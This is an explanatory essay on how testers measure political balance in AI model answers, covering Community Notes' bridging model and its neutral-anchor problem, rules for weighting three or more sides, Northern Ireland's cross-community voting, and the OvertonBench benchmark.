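For GPT-5.5, removing the word limit accounts for about 18 percentage points of the drop, removing the other instructions for 28, and the 30% rule for 18. For Claude, the figures are about 21, 7 and 9. Most of the drop came from letting the models answer normally. One of the other instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue one side, though the evidence for this is within the margin of error.

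The split depends on the order of the steps. These figures don't show how the rule would have affected 30-word answers. An analyst could find out by using the Post's own labels to drop the fringe questions from the original results and then recalculating.

Unlike the other changes, the rule does not alter any answers and only removes some from the count. The published percentages fit 150 answers per model before the rule and 95 after it, which would mean five answers per question, with 30 questions before and 19 after. If so, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 36 of its 55 answers to the 11 rejected questions (65%), but in 15 of its 95 answers to the others (16%). Most of the one-sided answers that remained after the instructions were removed thus came from the rejected questions.

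The choice of grader mattered little here. When the author used GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the reporter, its labels matched 178 of the Post's 180. The Post and its critic disagreed mainly about which questions to ask and how to ask them.

Stricter scoring made more difference. The author had models check for any preference for the left's arguments, even in answers that presented both sides. On the admitted questions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's showed such a preference. The rule for admitting questions weakens the claim that these models conceal conservative arguments, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 treats those arguments equally.

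The 30% rule is a useful check on whoever writes the sides, because it requires evidence that real people hold both positions. But the threshold is arbitrary. A question with 29% support on one side is not much more fringe than one with 31%, so a tester should report results at several thresholds. The rule also relies on party. If a dispute divides both parties internally, the rule would exclude it when one answer had too few supporters in the party the tester assigned it to.

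More seriously, the rule excludes the small groups for whom expert reconstruction is most useful. A position held by 5% of Republicans may be cruel or silly, or it may be a considered view that deserves a sentence in a textbook. Testers could put such questions in a separate category and require only that the minority view be described accurately, not that it get equal space.

The rule doesn't cover wording either. The Post also asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach or academic freedom should prevail. Many conservatives who want elected officials to have some say over public universities would deny that they oppose academic freedom. Even if a poll found that 30% of Republicans chose the first answer, most of those who did might still think the question misrepresented them.

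### Letting each side check its own position

The obvious remedy is to show the written positions to people who hold them before using them to judge anything. This would take much less work than asking people to rate every answer. If Anthropic wrote one statement for each of the two sides of its 150 topics and had fifty people read each statement, that would make 15,000 readings, about half as many as Stray and colleagues needed for 20 issues. The company could reuse the approved statements for new models until opinion or the debate changed.

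Some evidence already suggests that such checks would often succeed. In the study by Stray and colleagues, each side on average rated GPT-5.4's argument for that side's position above every other kind of response. So on familiar American issues, a model can write a case that the position's supporters broadly accept.

But people may approve of a mediocre argument because it supports their conclusion. A better check would be to show them the expert's statement alongside one by a committed supporter, without saying who wrote which, and ask which makes their case better. If they consistently prefer the supporter's version, the expert has missed something.

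Opponents could also read the statement, with the narrower task of challenging its facts. They have a motive to find false claims, as The Jerusalem Post did in the Palestinian narrative. Someone should check any fact they challenge, but they shouldn't be able to delete an argument because they find it offensive. The Israeli and Palestinian teachers did roughly this when they questioned each other's drafts but left each side in charge of its own column.

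Choosing reviewers raises the same problem as choosing the sides. A developer who picks conservatives from its own contacts will probably get agreeable ones, and the teachers who met in Jerusalem were more tolerant than the ministries that banned their book. The developer would have less room to choose if a survey company recruited reviewers by their answers on the issue itself. Reviewers should also be able to say that a statement describes somebody else's view, since people who want abortion to be legal in all cases may not recognise their view in a statement written for those who would allow it in most.

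Graders still have to apply the approved statements correctly. A model grader might have an excellent description of the case for vouchers and still fail to detect that an answer omits half of it. The tester could give supporters and opponents a few hundred of the graded answers and compare their verdicts with the model's. If the verdicts differ mainly on answers about religion, for example, people should grade that topic instead of the model.

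For a dispute like the one over the nineteenth-century tariff, historians who disagree with each other would have to check the statements. They could compare each one with the speeches, petitions and pamphlets of the time, and mark any argument missing from the statement.

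## Whether ratings alone can show who is neutral

Experts who write down each side's position have to decide for themselves where the middle lies. X's model for Community Notes estimates everyone's position from the ratings, but Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone can't determine the anchor, the viewpoint that counts as neutral. Either a person chooses the anchor or the software uses a default setting.

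### One set of ratings, two rankings

Gamba and colleagues use X's equation without the terms for generosity. A reviewer at position $u$ rates a note of quality $q$ and leaning $v$ at $q + uv$. In their example, three reviewers rate two notes. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), while note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1).

| Reviewer's position | Rating of note A | Rating of note B | Position after the anchor moves by 1 |
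|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 2.60 | 1 |

The reviewer at 0 is neutral, so their ratings equal the notes' quality. Suppose an analyst who sees only the six ratings places the anchor one unit further to the right. Every reviewer's position falls by 1. To reproduce the same ratings, the analyst has to lower note A's quality to −0.2 and raise note B's to 1.6. For example, the last reviewer's rating of note B is now 1.6 + 1 × 1, which is still 2.6. All six ratings are the same, but note B now has the higher quality.

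In general, if the anchor moves by $\gamma$, each position becomes $u - \gamma$ and each quality becomes $q + \gamma v$, and the two changes cancel out in every rating. Here the order reverses once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order. More ratings from the same people don't help, because each new rating fits both descriptions equally well. A cleverer method that uses only ratings doesn't help either.

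The ratings do show who disagrees with whom. The reviewers at −0.5 and 0 stay half a unit apart wherever the anchor is, and the third reviewer stays far from both. So a model can infer the line and the order of people along it from the ratings, but not which point on it is the middle.

Researchers still often treat zero as neutral. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) follows a Community Notes convention that classes raters between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral, those below as left and those above as right. If the zero point moved by 0.3, different people would be classed as neutral.

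### Why the penalty favours the average reviewer

X's software returns a single answer because it penalises large numbers. One part of the penalty adds up the squares of the reviewers' positions. If three reviewers are at −0.5, 0 and 2 when the anchor is at 0, the squares add up to 4.25. Moving the anchor to 0.5, the reviewers' average, changes their positions to −1, −0.5 and 1.5 and lowers the total to 3.5, the minimum. This part of the penalty therefore pushes the software towards treating the average reviewer as neutral.

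The penalty on the notes' quality is lowest at a different anchor, 0.1, where both notes have a quality of 0.7, so that penalty alone would produce a tie. Gamba and colleagues calculate that when both penalties have the same weight, the anchor settles at about 0.31. The worse note, B, then scores higher (0.91, against 0.49 for note A) because the reviewers lean right on average.

Their theorem generalises this. If $\mu_u$ is the average reviewer's true position, the model puts the anchor at

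$$\gamma^* = s\,\mu_u, \qquad 0 < s < 1$$

The anchor lies between the truly neutral viewpoint and the average reviewer, and the model is guaranteed to rank the notes correctly only if the average reviewer is neutral.

This weakens the case for using the model instead of a simple average. In the earlier example of nine raters at +1 and one at −1, the model scored the note that pleased both sides higher only because the raters' positions were fixed in advance. Their average position is 0.8. If the anchor moved to 0.8, the divisive note would score 0.9 and the other 0.79, the same as their ordinary averages. The divisive note scores higher once the anchor has moved by about 0.56. Bridging therefore protects a small side only while the anchor stays well away from the average rater.

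The theorem assumes that ratings follow the formula, that disagreement runs along a single line, and that the penalty is very weak. It also assumes that the notes' average quality and average leaning are both zero, and that quality is unrelated to leaning. Gamba and colleagues also leave out X's missing ratings and filters. These assumptions are strong, but most of them make the model's task easier, so its failure under them suggests that it can also fail in more realistic conditions.

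The assumption that quality is unrelated to leaning is the most likely to fail in a real dispute. If one side has made more false claims, the notes correcting it may be better on average. The penalty on quality then works against those notes, because it is smallest when the two sides' notes look equally good. This can distort the ranking even if the average reviewer is neutral.

In simulations with 101 reviewers and 100 notes, the anchor followed the average reviewer much as the theorem predicts. When the average reviewer was neutral, the ten notes that the model ranked highest had almost the same total quality as the ten best. When the average was 2 units to either side, the total was 21% lower. Gamba and colleagues also simulated reviewers who preferred notes close to their own position, so that a moderate disliked extreme notes from their own side. With these reviewers, the model lost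 about 14% of the available quality even when the pool was balanced. This kind of preference seems to describe many readers more realistically than the formula the model assumes.

The balance between the two penalties had a large effect. With the average reviewer at 2, Gamba and colleagues raised the weight on quality from 0.1 to 10 times the weight on positions, and the estimated anchor fell from 1.69 to 0.04. In the version Wojcik and colleagues published, the weight on the note term was five times the weight on positions. Other things being equal, this should reduce the pull towards the average rater and increase the pull towards treating both sides' notes as equally good. An engineer would probably choose this ratio to improve the model's predictions, without thinking of it as a decision about who is neutral.

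### Who the average rater is

If the anchor follows the average rater, it depends on who volunteers to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that roughly a fifth of the raters supplied four-fifths of the ratings.

They also estimated raters' politics from how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. On a scale from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican), the average rater was at −0.08, close to the middle. But the most active tenth of raters leaned Republican and divided more sharply into two groups. In the theorem everyone rates every note, so the average over people is the same as the average over ratings. On X the two averages may fall on opposite sides of the middle, and it isn't clear which one the anchor depends on.

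The estimates of raters' politics are rough. Someone who rates a note as helpful when it corrects a Democrat gets a point towards the Republican end, even if the note is right. A careful rater who mostly sees misleading posts by Democrats would therefore look like a Republican partisan.

Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without the most active raters. Leaving out just the top ten disqualified 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had qualified for display, about 3%, which is a large effect for ten people. But dropping any large batch of ratings would change the results for some notes close to the cut-off. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect comes from who these raters are.

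The raters also differ from note to note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) studied notes that X had displayed and later withdrawn. When it left out the raters it classed as dissimilar, the estimated helpfulness of these notes rose more than it did for notes that stayed up. Whether a note counts as fair on a given day may therefore depend on who has rated it so far.

X filters out raters who often disagree with the verdicts. This also shifts the average because, as Gamba and colleagues point out, the average depends on which reviewers count.

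### Whether the other methods escape

A party-based test that averages the two sides' approval also needs an anchor. If the average Democrat is at $u_D$ and the average Republican is at $u_R$, giving the parties equal weight puts the anchor at the midpoint, $(u_D + u_R)/2$, however many members each party has.

The rule that Stray and colleagues use is less sensitive to where the anchor is. It uses the gap between the two sides' approval, which in this model is $v(u_R - u_D)$ for sides made up of Democrats and Republicans. Moving the anchor shifts both positions equally and leaves the gap unchanged, so a text with no leaning has no gap wherever the middle is. But the rule works only if both sides rate equally generously. If conservatives rate everything an AI model writes 0.1 lower than liberals do, the text with equal approval will lean towards conservatives by just enough to offset that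 0.1. A tester could check for this by asking both sides to rate texts on nonpolitical subjects.

Requiring approval from both sides also reduces the problem on X. Gamba and colleagues observe that only notes with high quality and little leaning can satisfy raters at both ends of the line, and the scores of these notes barely depend on the anchor. For a note within X's leaning limit of 0.5, moving the anchor by 0.2 changes the quality score by at most 0.1. The choice of anchor therefore matters most when every available text is slanted and the tester has to pick the least bad one.

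The midpoint of a survey question lies between its two answers, and rewording a question about vouchers can move many people from one side to the other. Experts also choose a midpoint when they decide what belongs in the centre of their scale, as AllSides' editors do with news outlets.

All of these methods require someone to make a choice that affects where the middle falls, but with most of them readers can see that choice. A reader can object that a question was loaded or that two parties of unequal size shouldn't count equally, but few would think to object to the ratio between two penalty weights. Model graders are an exception among the expert methods, because the developer publishes the instructions but nobody can easily see which position the grader treats as the middle.

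### Adding declared identities or a representative panel

A tester could keep the line found from the ratings but use other information to set the anchor. For example, the tester could ask some of the raters which party they support, or where they stand on the issue, and place the anchor halfway between the two groups' average positions. The tester should choose these raters at random, because their answers would now determine the anchor instead of only labelling the two ends of the line.

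Another way is to recruit a nationally representative panel and have its members rate the same texts. The anchor would then be the average citizen, who need not be in the middle of a dispute. On the death penalty, for example, Pew found 66% in favor and 32% opposed. If supporters are at +1 and opponents at −1, the average American is at about +0.35, a mild supporter. Counting both sides equally would put the anchor at 0.

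The choice between these anchors depends on the purpose of the test. Anchoring at the average citizen favours the text with the highest average approval in the population, which suits a public broadcaster that wants to satisfy as many people as possible. Giving the sides equal weight suits a developer that wants the smaller side to trust its answers as much as the larger side does.

Gamba and colleagues suggest two other sources of information. Experts could grade some of the notes, which would put the anchor at the experts' viewpoint. Or the model could use facts about a note, such as whether it cites sources, as direct evidence of quality. Using such facts might work for corrections of false claims, but it would be harder to defend on school vouchers, where readers disagree about which sources to trust.

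The formula shows how much the result depends on the tester's choice of anchor. In the three-reviewer example, note A wins if the anchor is below 0.1 and note B wins if it is above. Publishing this threshold would let readers who place the middle elsewhere see whether their anchor would change the winner.

### Whether sides stay put when approval is rewarded

People may rate differently once they know that agreement across sides decides which notes appear. The discussion so far has treated raters' positions as fixed and assumed that the model estimates them.

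Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied the change from majority rule to bridging at the end of February 2022, which a banner announced to contributors. The researchers compared the eight months before with the seven months after, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors (people active in both periods count twice). Before the change, contributors' estimated positions formed two distinct peaks, one on each side. Afterwards the peaks became less distinct.

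The anchor problem doesn't undermine this finding. The researchers' monthly measure of how two-peaked the positions are depends only on the shape of the distribution, so shifting every position by the same amount doesn't change it.

The researchers also mapped who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably, without using the estimated positions. They then looked for the division into two groups with the fewest exceptions, such as unfavourable relationships within a group. On a scale where 0 means the division is no clearer than chance and 1 means it is perfect, the score fell from 0.740 in the first period to 0.649 in the second, while the share of unfavourable relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors became more critical of each other, but their criticism followed a single dividing line less closely. Both changes were larger when the researchers limited the second period to people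 who had already taken part in the first, so newcomers don't explain them.

It is less certain that the new rule was the cause, because the study had no comparison group and Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the change. Contributors may have become harder to sort into two sides partly because they were rating notes about a war that divided them differently. The researchers did not compare topics to check this.

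The blurring of the sides could mean that people had started to judge opponents' notes on their merits, or that they had learned to hide their disagreement. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found signs that people were hiding disagreement after a later change, the introduction of Rating Impact in September 2022. This score rises when a person's ratings match the eventual verdicts and falls when they don't. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes.

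After this change, the share of raters on the smaller side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the middle. Relative to other raters, they also gave 7.5 percentage points less of their rating activity to notes on controversial topics. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between a rater's estimated side and their actual ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. One would expect this if people in the minority were guessing the verdict instead of giving their own opinion.

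Other explanations are possible. Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, in the middle of the period after the change, and both the users and the topics may have changed. The shrinking minority is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model re-estimates the anchor each week, so a rater near zero can switch sides without changing any ratings. The fall in the correlation among long-standing raters is more persuasive, since newcomers can't have directly caused it.

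Bertani and colleagues suggest that Rating Impact might also explain the rise in unfavourable relationships, because finding a flaw in a note takes less effort than checking its sources. But Rating Impact arrived in the last month of their second period, too late to explain most of a change measured from March.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also analyse conformity mathematically. If everyone reports their honest opinion, the model recovers a note's helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people mix their opinion with a guess about the verdict, it generally doesn't, and some members of the minority appear on the majority's side. The proof for honest raters assumes that the average rater's position is known in advance, but according to Gamba and colleagues, the ratings can't supply this information.

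A tester should therefore identify the sides from the ratings of people who have nothing to gain from agreeing with the outcome. X breaks this rule, because contributors earn the right to write notes partly by giving ratings that match the verdicts.

### Coordinated rating and false self-description

Some people will rate dishonestly to change a verdict. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. They found that a small minority of raters could keep good notes from being published by deliberately rating them low. X's filter caught such raters while they were rare, but it stopped working once there were enough of them to influence the verdicts it relies on. The simulated raters behave more simply than real ones, so the exact thresholds may not apply to X.

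Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behaviour the model can predict well. A person who consistently disagrees with the majority would then keep their influence. Goyal and colleagues object that a pure partisan is the easiest rater to predict. In their data, this kind of weight rose sharply towards the ends of the line, so the most extreme raters would have the most influence.

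Their own proposal also gives each rater a weight, $\rho$, but bases it on how closely the person's ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes, after removing the rater's generosity and slant. Someone who rates purely by side, or at random, loses influence. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, adding simulated groups that marked down good notes from the other side. The scores of the targeted notes moved 8% to 39% less than in the standard model, which is a useful reduction, but the attacks still had an effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could build up a good record honestly and then misuse it.

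The weight does not show who is neutral either. In their model, a rating depends on $\rho q + uv$, where $q$ is quality and $u$ is the rater's position. Moving the anchor by $\gamma$ changes quality to $q + \gamma v$ and the rater's position to $u - \rho\gamma$, but every predicted rating stays the same. If the anchor is off-centre, "quality" includes some slant, and people who share that slant may gain influence for tracking it.

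Tests that rely on people to declare their side face a different risk, because someone who wants a text to pass can claim to belong to the side that dislikes it. Suppose Democrats are at −1 and Republicans at +1, but one in ten self-described Republicans is a Democrat. The average self-described Republican is then at 0.8, and an anchor halfway between the sides moves from 0 to −0.1. In the three-reviewer example, moving the anchor by the same amount in the other direction would make notes A and B tie.

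A tester can reduce this risk by using the party affiliations that people reported to a survey company before anyone knew about the test. Comparing people's declared party with their ratings would also reveal those whose ratings are unusual for their party. But the tester shouldn't remove people just for being unusual, because some Republicans do have liberal values, and a panel without them would make the two sides look further apart than they are.

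## How many sides to count when an issue has three or more positions

An anchor halfway between two groups makes sense only if there are two groups, and on school vouchers there could easily be three. Suppose 45% of people want the state to offer vouchers to every family, 40% want no vouchers, and 15% want them for poor families only. Text X gives the case for universal vouchers and the case against having any, but leaves out the option of limiting them to poor families. Text Y covers all three positions, so it has less room for each.

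| Invented text | Vouchers for all (45%) | No vouchers (40%) | Poor families only (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Y | 65% | 65% | 60% |

### What a two-sided test does to the third position

If the tester leaves out the 15%, X wins easily because both large sides prefer it.

The tester could instead make the 15% say whether they favour or oppose vouchers, which would merge them with a neighbouring side, as happened to the middle answers on abortion. If they all join the supporters, 65% of the merged side approve of X and about 64% approve of Y. If they all join the opponents, about 64% of the merged side approve of each text. In both cases, the large side they didn't join still approves of X more than Y, by 80% to 65%. Under the rule that Stray and colleagues use, the tester would still discard Y before comparing any gaps, however the 15% divide between the two sides.

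A single-line model, like the one behind Community Notes, predicts that approval of a text changes steadily from one end to the other. If 80% of people at each end approve of X, it predicts 80% approval everywhere in between. No position on the line would produce the 20% approval actually found among the 15%, even though treating them as the middle seems more natural because their proposal lies between the other two. People in the middle can have their own proposal, and a text can satisfy both ends without mentioning it.

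### Comparing the aggregation rules

Once the tester counts the third side separately, the winner depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Text X | Text Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two large sides | 80% | 65% | X |
| Average weighted by population | 71% | 64.25% | X |
| Average with all three sides equal | 60% | 63.3% | Y |
| Minimum | 20% | 60% | Y |
| Product | 0.128 | 0.254 | Y |
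| Share of sides where at least half approve | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Y |

The weights matter more here than the type of formula. X wins on an average that weights the sides by size, while Y wins if they count equally. With weighting by size, Y would win only if the third side made up more than about 27% of the population.

The rules that count sides equally differ in how much strong approval from one side can make up for weak approval from another. Y would lose to X on the equal average if its approval among the 15% fell below 50%, on the product if it fell below about 30%, and on the minimum only if it fell below 20%. Under the minimum, it doesn't matter that each large side's approval is 15 points lower for Y than for X.

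A raw product, like the one Polis uses, shrinks as sides are added. Taking the $n$th root for $n$ sides (the cube root for three) solves this. The two products become about 50% for X and 63% for Y, which a tester can compare with scores on an issue that has two sides or five.

In a footnote, Stray and colleagues also mention aiming for approval in proportion to each side's size. That would favour X, because the approval sought from a side with 15% of the population would be only a third of that sought from a side with 45%. This seems a poor standard for fairness, because members of a small group have as much reason as anyone else to want their view described properly, even though it may deserve less space in a text.

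### How a 2% side gets a veto

Suppose there is also a fourth side, the 2% of people who believe that public schools are a plot to make children obedient. They approve only of texts that present this as fact, as text Z does. The other three sides' shares are slightly smaller as a result.

| Text | Approval from the three larger sides | Approval from the 2% | Minimum | Average weighted by population |
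|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80%, 80%, 20% | 0% | 0% | 69.6% |
| Y | 65%, 65%, 60% | 0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Z | 10%, 10%, 10% | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |

If half of every side has to approve, the 2% can veto X and Y, and Z fails too. The result is worse if the tester picks the text whose lowest approval rate from any side is highest, because Z then wins although only about 12% of people approve of it. Z also wins if the tester multiplies the sides' approval rates, since X and Y both score zero.

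Polis's formula includes a small correction that stops any group from scoring exactly zero, which helps in a small conversation. With 1,000 voters, Y scores about 0.011, X 0.006 and Z 0.001. But the correction matters less as groups grow, and Z scores highest again once the 2% group has more than about 280 members, in a conversation of about 14,000 people.

So a tester who uses the minimum or the product needs a separate rule for deciding which groups count as sides. The simplest rule is to name the sides in advance.

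### The Northern Ireland Assembly's two protected sides

The Northern Ireland Assembly names its sides in law. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of the Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but some need "cross-community support". The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* explains that thirty members can also demand a cross-community vote through a petition of concern.

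The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* gives two ways of reaching cross-community support. Let $a$ be the share of all voting members who are in favour, $n$ the share of voting nationalists and $u$ the share of voting unionists. The measure passes if

$$(a > 0.5,\ n > 0.5,\ u > 0.5) \quad \text{or} \quad (a \ge 0.6,\ n \ge 0.4,\ u \ge 0.4)$$

The first version is called parallel consent. The second lets a measure pass without a majority in one community if it has more support overall.

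| Designation | Members in late 2026 | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 36 | Democratic Unionist Party 25, Ulster Unionist Party 8, Traditional Unionist Voice 1, independents 2 |
| Nationalist | 35 | Sinn Féin 27, Social Democratic and Labour Party 8 |
| Other | 18 | Alliance 17, People Before Profit 1 |

The remaining member is the Speaker, who has no designation. If the other 89 all vote, a measure backed by every nationalist, every "other" and 14 unionists has 67 votes, or 75%, but fails because it needs one more unionist. A measure that every unionist and nationalist supports passes even if all 18 "others" oppose it. Any 22 unionists or any 22 nationalists can block a cross-community vote, so the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin can each block one alone.

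The law also limits when members can change designation. In 2001, three Alliance members temporarily redesignated as unionists so that the Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, could return as First Minister. A later amendment to the Act allows members to change designation only if they join, leave or change parties. This serves the same purpose as using party affiliations that raters declared before a test.

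### The complaint of the "others" and the defence of the rule

Alliance Party Assembly member Kellie Armstrong argues in the party's *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong* that Stormont's designation system disenfranchises the growing number of people who are neither unionist nor nationalist. Armstrong was speaking after a vote on the Windsor Framework, which governs Northern Ireland's trade after Brexit. The vote needed only a simple majority, and Armstrong called it the first on a major issue in which the votes of members who are neither had counted the same as everyone else's.

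Votes from people who are neither unionist nor nationalist count towards the overall total and can decide the result when both communities are divided, although only unionists and nationalists have a second threshold of their own. The press release therefore goes slightly too far when it also says that the system "effectively ignores" people who are neither.

The others are not simply halfway between the two communities, either. Slugger O'Toole's *What ‘Before the Vote’ gets right and wrong about the centre ground* (2026), a post on a Northern Irish politics blog, reports that in an October poll, Alliance and Green voters were more undecided about Irish unity than any other party's voters. Another post on the blog, *To Dream the Impossible Dream* (2026), quotes the Alliance leader Naomi Long, who said in an interview a few years earlier that health care, the cost of living and climate change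 were gripping people then, not the constitutional question. A text could put the cases for the union and for a united Ireland equally well and still leave out her view.

The political scientist Allison McCulloch (2021), in *Submission to Assembly and Executive Review Committee on Designations*, gives both the complaint and the defence. "Other" is a residual category of people who are defined by what they are not and don't necessarily share an identity. Designation may also entrench the division it was meant to manage. But it has helped two communities with a violent history to share power, and McCulloch says there were "strong and compelling reasons" for concentrating on them. The protected parties also aren't simply imposing the rule on everyone else. According to agendaNi's *Support for Assembly reform widespread*, power-sharing is still the most popular system among unionists, nationalists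 and people who are neither, though most of those surveyed want changes to it.

Armstrong, in *Designating as ‘other’*, would replace designation with a weighted majority, so that a measure needs a large share of all votes and nobody needs a label. McCulloch suggests that a threshold between 60% and 65% might work, but warns that the right figure depends on each group's share of seats. In the present Assembly, with 89 members voting, a 60% threshold requires 54 votes. Unionists and others together have exactly 54, so they could pass a measure that every nationalist opposed. Nationalists and others have 53, one too few to pass a measure that every unionist opposed. A 65% threshold requires 58 votes, which neither combination has.

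A weighted majority would not help the third side in the voucher example. If a text needed approval from 65% of all readers, X would pass with 71% and Y would narrowly fail. A rule like this protects only groups large enough to block a text, which at 65% means more than a third of the readers.

The list of protected sides is also hard to change once it exists. Armstrong's committee proposed new procedures for petitions of concern in November 2026, and these need cross-community approval themselves. In *Everyone was delighted with Simon Harris’s unity plan*, an Irish Times column, Emerson (2026) writes that unionists and nationalists agree that Alliance is in their way. But at least one protected party is open to change. The nationalist SDLP wants less reliance on designation in the long run, according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026).

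The Assembly's rule is easiest to defend where one community might use its power against the other. An unfair text is less dangerous than an unfair law, and its usual fault is leaving out someone's view. That can happen to people who are neither unionist nor nationalist as easily as to those who are, so the case for protecting only two sides is much weaker for a textbook than for a parliament.

Some parliaments have softer vetoes. In Belgium, McCulloch explains, three-quarters of the members of a language group can sign a reasoned motion saying that a bill would gravely damage relations between the communities. Ministers, half Dutch-speaking and half French-speaking, then have 30 days to give a recommendation. The motion delays the bill but can't block it. A tester could similarly let a small side demand a reasoned review of a text without letting it decide the verdict. The 2% in the voucher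 example would have to give evidence for the plot, and the reviewers could reject it.

### Groups named in advance and groups that form themselves

*Self-Determination versus Pre-Determination of Ethnic Minorities in Power-Sharing Systems*, a 1995 essay by Arend Lijphart, who developed the theory of power-sharing, compares two ways of choosing the groups that share power. A constitution can name the groups in advance, or it can let them form themselves, for example by voting for parties under proportional representation. Lijphart preferred letting groups form themselves. Naming them in advance requires deciding which ones count, which may be part of the dispute. People may also be assigned to a group they reject or left without one, and the list stays the same while the population changes.

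Northern Ireland uses both methods. Each constituency elects five members by proportional representation, so a like-minded group with just over a sixth of the votes can win a seat, whatever it calls itself. Alliance won its 17 seats this way. Once elected, members choose their own designation, but the law fixes which designations have a veto.

Most endorsement tests name their sides before anyone reads the text. The sides may be Democrats and Republicans, or the supporters and opponents defined by a canonical question. Polis comes closer to letting groups form themselves, though a clustering algorithm sets the boundaries and the members may never have thought of themselves as a group. One advantage of a fixed list is that a small group on it keeps its protection even when its members are divided or badly organised.

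### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a test of AI answers built around groups that nobody names in advance. The test is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. An ideal answer would represent every view in the window.

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and the other 45 cover subjects such as work, religion and family. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight AI models represented that view, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then used the clustering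 method from Polis to group people by their votes.

If a question has $k$ groups and $\bar r_i$ is the average rating that group $i$ gives an answer, the answer's coverage is

$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\bar r_i \ge 4]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the group's average is at least 4 ("mostly represented") and 0 otherwise. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A second version weights each group by its size.

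On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. An answer that represented only these two viewpoints would score 0.33 (2/6) if all viewpoints counted equally, and about 0.66 if each counted in proportion to how many participants held it.

| | Viewpoints equal | Weighted by size |
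|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| One viewpoint covered per question (the largest, in the weighted version) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Every viewpoint that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

DeepSeek V3 did best overall, and it was the only one of the eight models to beat, on the weighted score, a hypothetical answer that represented just the largest group on each question. The other seven often failed to satisfy even that group. Rankings also changed with the subject. On the political questions, OpenAI's o4-mini came first, and DeepSeek V3 came last when all viewpoints counted equally.

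The low scores partly reflect a strict cut-off. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but in practice they require an average rating of at least 4. A group in which 60% give a 5 and 40% give a 2 averages 3.8, so its viewpoint doesn't count as covered. The researchers found that other cut-offs gave similar rankings, though the scores would change.

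The groups are also very small. About 60 people answered each question and, judging by the 0.17 in the table, a typical question had roughly six viewpoints, so an average group had about ten members. The 5% on gun control were probably three people, which is enough to show that a view exists but too few to tell whether its holders generally feel represented.

The researchers also compared their scores with how slanted partisans found the models in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). If this is right, a tester who rewards answers for seeming less partisan might be favouring bland ones that leave views out. But the comparison covers only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

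To save money, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they got it by replacing one model's ratings at a time with predictions and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from second-last to first. The prediction method is therefore not yet a good substitute for asking people.

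### Rewarding every extra view

Coverage avoids the small-side veto. In the voucher example, a side counts as covered if at least half of it approves, so Y covers three of the four sides, X covers two and Z covers one. Disapproval from the 2% side lowers Y's score but can't make Z the winner.

But coverage has the opposite weakness. Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer includes more perspectives, even though including one group's view may lower another group's approval, and long answers are harder to read. The score may not improve if the answer has to stay short, because an extra view takes up room and the groups already included may feel less well represented. But if the answer can grow, the score doesn't discourage a writer from adding a paragraph for the 2%, then another for the next tiny group, because participants rate only whether their own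 view is there.

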